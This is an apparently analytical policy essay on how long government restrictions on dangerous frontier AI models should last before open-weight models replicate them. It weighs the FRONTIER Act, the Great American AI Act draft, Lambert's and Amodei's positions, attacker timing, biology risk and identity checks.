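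In *6 months to live for open models*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expected the US government to ban or indefinitely delay open-weight models clearly stronger than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. He argued that criminals could still download a model banned only in the United States, and that only a global agreement could cap open models' capabilities. He also thought people overrated the security of hosted models, since outsiders had gained access to Mythos when its preview was most limited. He accused Anthropic of using complaints about distillation to get its competitors banned.

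Amodei denied wanting a ban and agreed with Lambert that one wouldn't stop criminals. In a July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that banning American businesses from using open models does nothing about misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead supports tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

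These measures would affect the lag differently. A ban on American use leaves the weights online, so it wouldn't lengthen the lag for attackers. Chip controls and obstacles to distillation could lengthen it. Compulsory testing would lengthen it by the duration of the test, or more if a model failed, but only where the developer cooperated. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish weights only after showing that the risks are manageable, which could delay publication indefinitely.

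CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) proposes legal duties for sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The think tank admits that files are hard to contain. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in 2025, but people could still download the weights. Duties on the main sites would therefore stop only casual users, though casual users matter most to the case for lasting restrictions.

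In early autumn, Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month without much visible harm. A wave of critical software flaws then became public, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

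If Lambert is right, each day of scarcity is worth less than Anthropic assumed, so a restriction should end sooner. The autumn's events don't settle the question, because nobody has shown how many of the attacks depended on an open-weight model.

### What Washington decided

The administration backed away from a broad ban in the summer of 2026. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes a New York Times account. Senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against these measures, and the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Several of those companies earn money from open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from restrictions on them.

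On 4 August the administration told AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift* (2026) described reports that the White House was preparing to include powerful ones in the testing. The framework's text was still secret in September, so outsiders couldn't check which policy the administration had chosen.

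Officials have put more pressure on Chinese companies over how they train their models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The chip rule followed in November. If this pressure works, the lag will grow, and restrictions imposed in 2027 will expire too soon if their dates are based on the lags of 2026.

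### Proposals with expiry dates

Most of the expiry dates proposed in 2026 would end a law or a set of duties. Only two of the proposals below would end a restriction on a particular model.

| Proposal | What would expire | Term | What would keep it in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Provisional emergency order on a model | 45 days | A final order |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Final emergency order on a model | 90 days | A fresh finding of imminent risk |
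| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Emergency measures taken before a court rules | "A set period" | A court upholding them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Duties on frontier developers | 3 years | New legislation |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Limits on state AI laws | 3 years | Reauthorisation by Congress |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Provisions for CAISI | 3 years | New legislation |

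The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would put a three-year limit on developers' duties (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would also put time limits on overriding state laws (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*) and on CAISI (Cato Institute). Three years is several times the open-weight lag, but the lag has little bearing on these limits because they are meant to make Congress reconsider a whole system of regulation.

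The FRONTIER Act is much closer to what an expiry date for access would need. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would go to Congress and would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions or the risk had passed. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

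These terms address most of Anthropic's complaints about the June 2026 order. That order lasted 18 days, so the 45-day limit would not have shortened it, but the government would have had to state a basis and conditions from the start.

A provisional order followed directly by a final one would last 135 days. The shortest hacking lag of 2026 was 131 days, so if the restriction began on the day of release, it would first come up for renewal at about the time an open-weight match became likely, apparently by coincidence.

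The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves it unclear whether an order would end once a downloadable model matches the restricted one. The bill defines catastrophic risk partly as help with weapons "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that its model's help is publicly available once a downloadable model offers the same. But the bill's exception for public information covers only information from "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from a downloadable model wouldn't count. The definition also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, regardless of whether other models can do the same. A commerce secretary could therefore keep renewing an order on a hacking model long after downloadable models match it.

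Congress could fix this by requiring each new finding to include a published comparison with the best open-weight models. Otherwise, the secretary would renew restrictions alone, as presidents do with national emergencies, although the hearing and court review would make renewal harder.

Officials could presumably also avoid the bill's expiry date by using export law. The bill would be the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but the June 2026 order cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and officials could cite that danger again.

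### Attackers who wait for the date

If officials publish an expiry date, attackers will know when to expect access and could choose their targets in advance and strike on the first day. With a cost ratio of 0.4, officials would also accept up to a 40% chance that no open-weight model matches the restricted one when the restriction ends, so attackers might gain a capability they could not get before.

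However, they would get a hosted model, with accounts, safeguards and records of use. Since launching Fable, Anthropic has kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Someone planning a serious attack might prefer to wait for an open-weight model, and developers often announce those release dates too.

Attackers can't rely on a published expiry date if officials may renew the restriction when tests show that no open-weight model has matched the restricted one. Defenders can treat the date as a deadline for repairs, at least where they have the staff to meet it. A secret date would give attackers no warning, but defenders and customers couldn't plan around it, and nobody outside the government would know if officials missed it.

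### A jump that nobody matches in time

An expiry date based on past lags may come too early for a model that is far ahead of all others. The public would then get access to a capability that was still scarce.

Renewal deals with most of this problem. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had applied from 7 April 2026 to Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability so far. A provisional order and a final one would have lasted until 20 August, and officials would have needed only one renewal to extend the restriction to 18 November, two weeks after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

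Officials could misuse this argument by claiming that every new model is too big a jump for past lags to apply. They should have to show the model's lead on the tests named in the order. Only a large lead would justify a later first expiry date.

### Danger after replication

Once an open-weight model matches the restricted one, the world becomes more dangerous, because attackers can use the capability without anyone watching. Despite the added danger, the restriction now mainly holds back defenders, so officials have more reason to open the hosted model to hospitals, small companies and volunteer maintainers who were never on the approved list. CEPS complains that early access to Mythos went to companies such as Amazon and Apple, which were already large enough to be included.

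Other protections have to be ready by the time a restriction expires. Anthropic's framework includes public investment in defences that work wherever a capability comes from, such as disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure. It warns that these take years to build, so a government that starts when the restriction expires will be too late. The lag shows how little time there is to prepare.

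The objection is much stronger for biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Software companies, by contrast, can send out a patch within weeks. If one casual user could cause a pandemic, keeping a hosted model from such users might do more good than harm for as long as the model was in service, even after an open-weight model matched it. Nobody has measured a lag in biology from which to calculate a date, either. An emergency order on biological skills should still expire unless officials renew it, so that they have to re-examine the evidence, but an open-weight match should not end it automatically.

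### Identity checks without an end date

Some controls may be worth keeping permanently because they do more good than harm even after open-weight models replicate the restricted capability. Identity checks for the most dangerous skills could qualify, since any customer who passes can use the model.

Anthropic admits that keeping customers' data harms its relations with them. A volunteer without an employer may also find it hard to prove that their security work is legitimate, and checks that are too strict will drive such people to open-weight models.

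An expiry date should end bans on whole groups, such as foreign nationals or everyone missing from a government list, and leave developers free to verify their customers. It can't force a developer to sell to everyone. But a check that rejects nearly every applicant is a ban in practice, and officials could prolong such a ban by informally asking a company to check customers strictly. The order should require the government to stop choosing a developer's customers, even informally, on the day the order expires.
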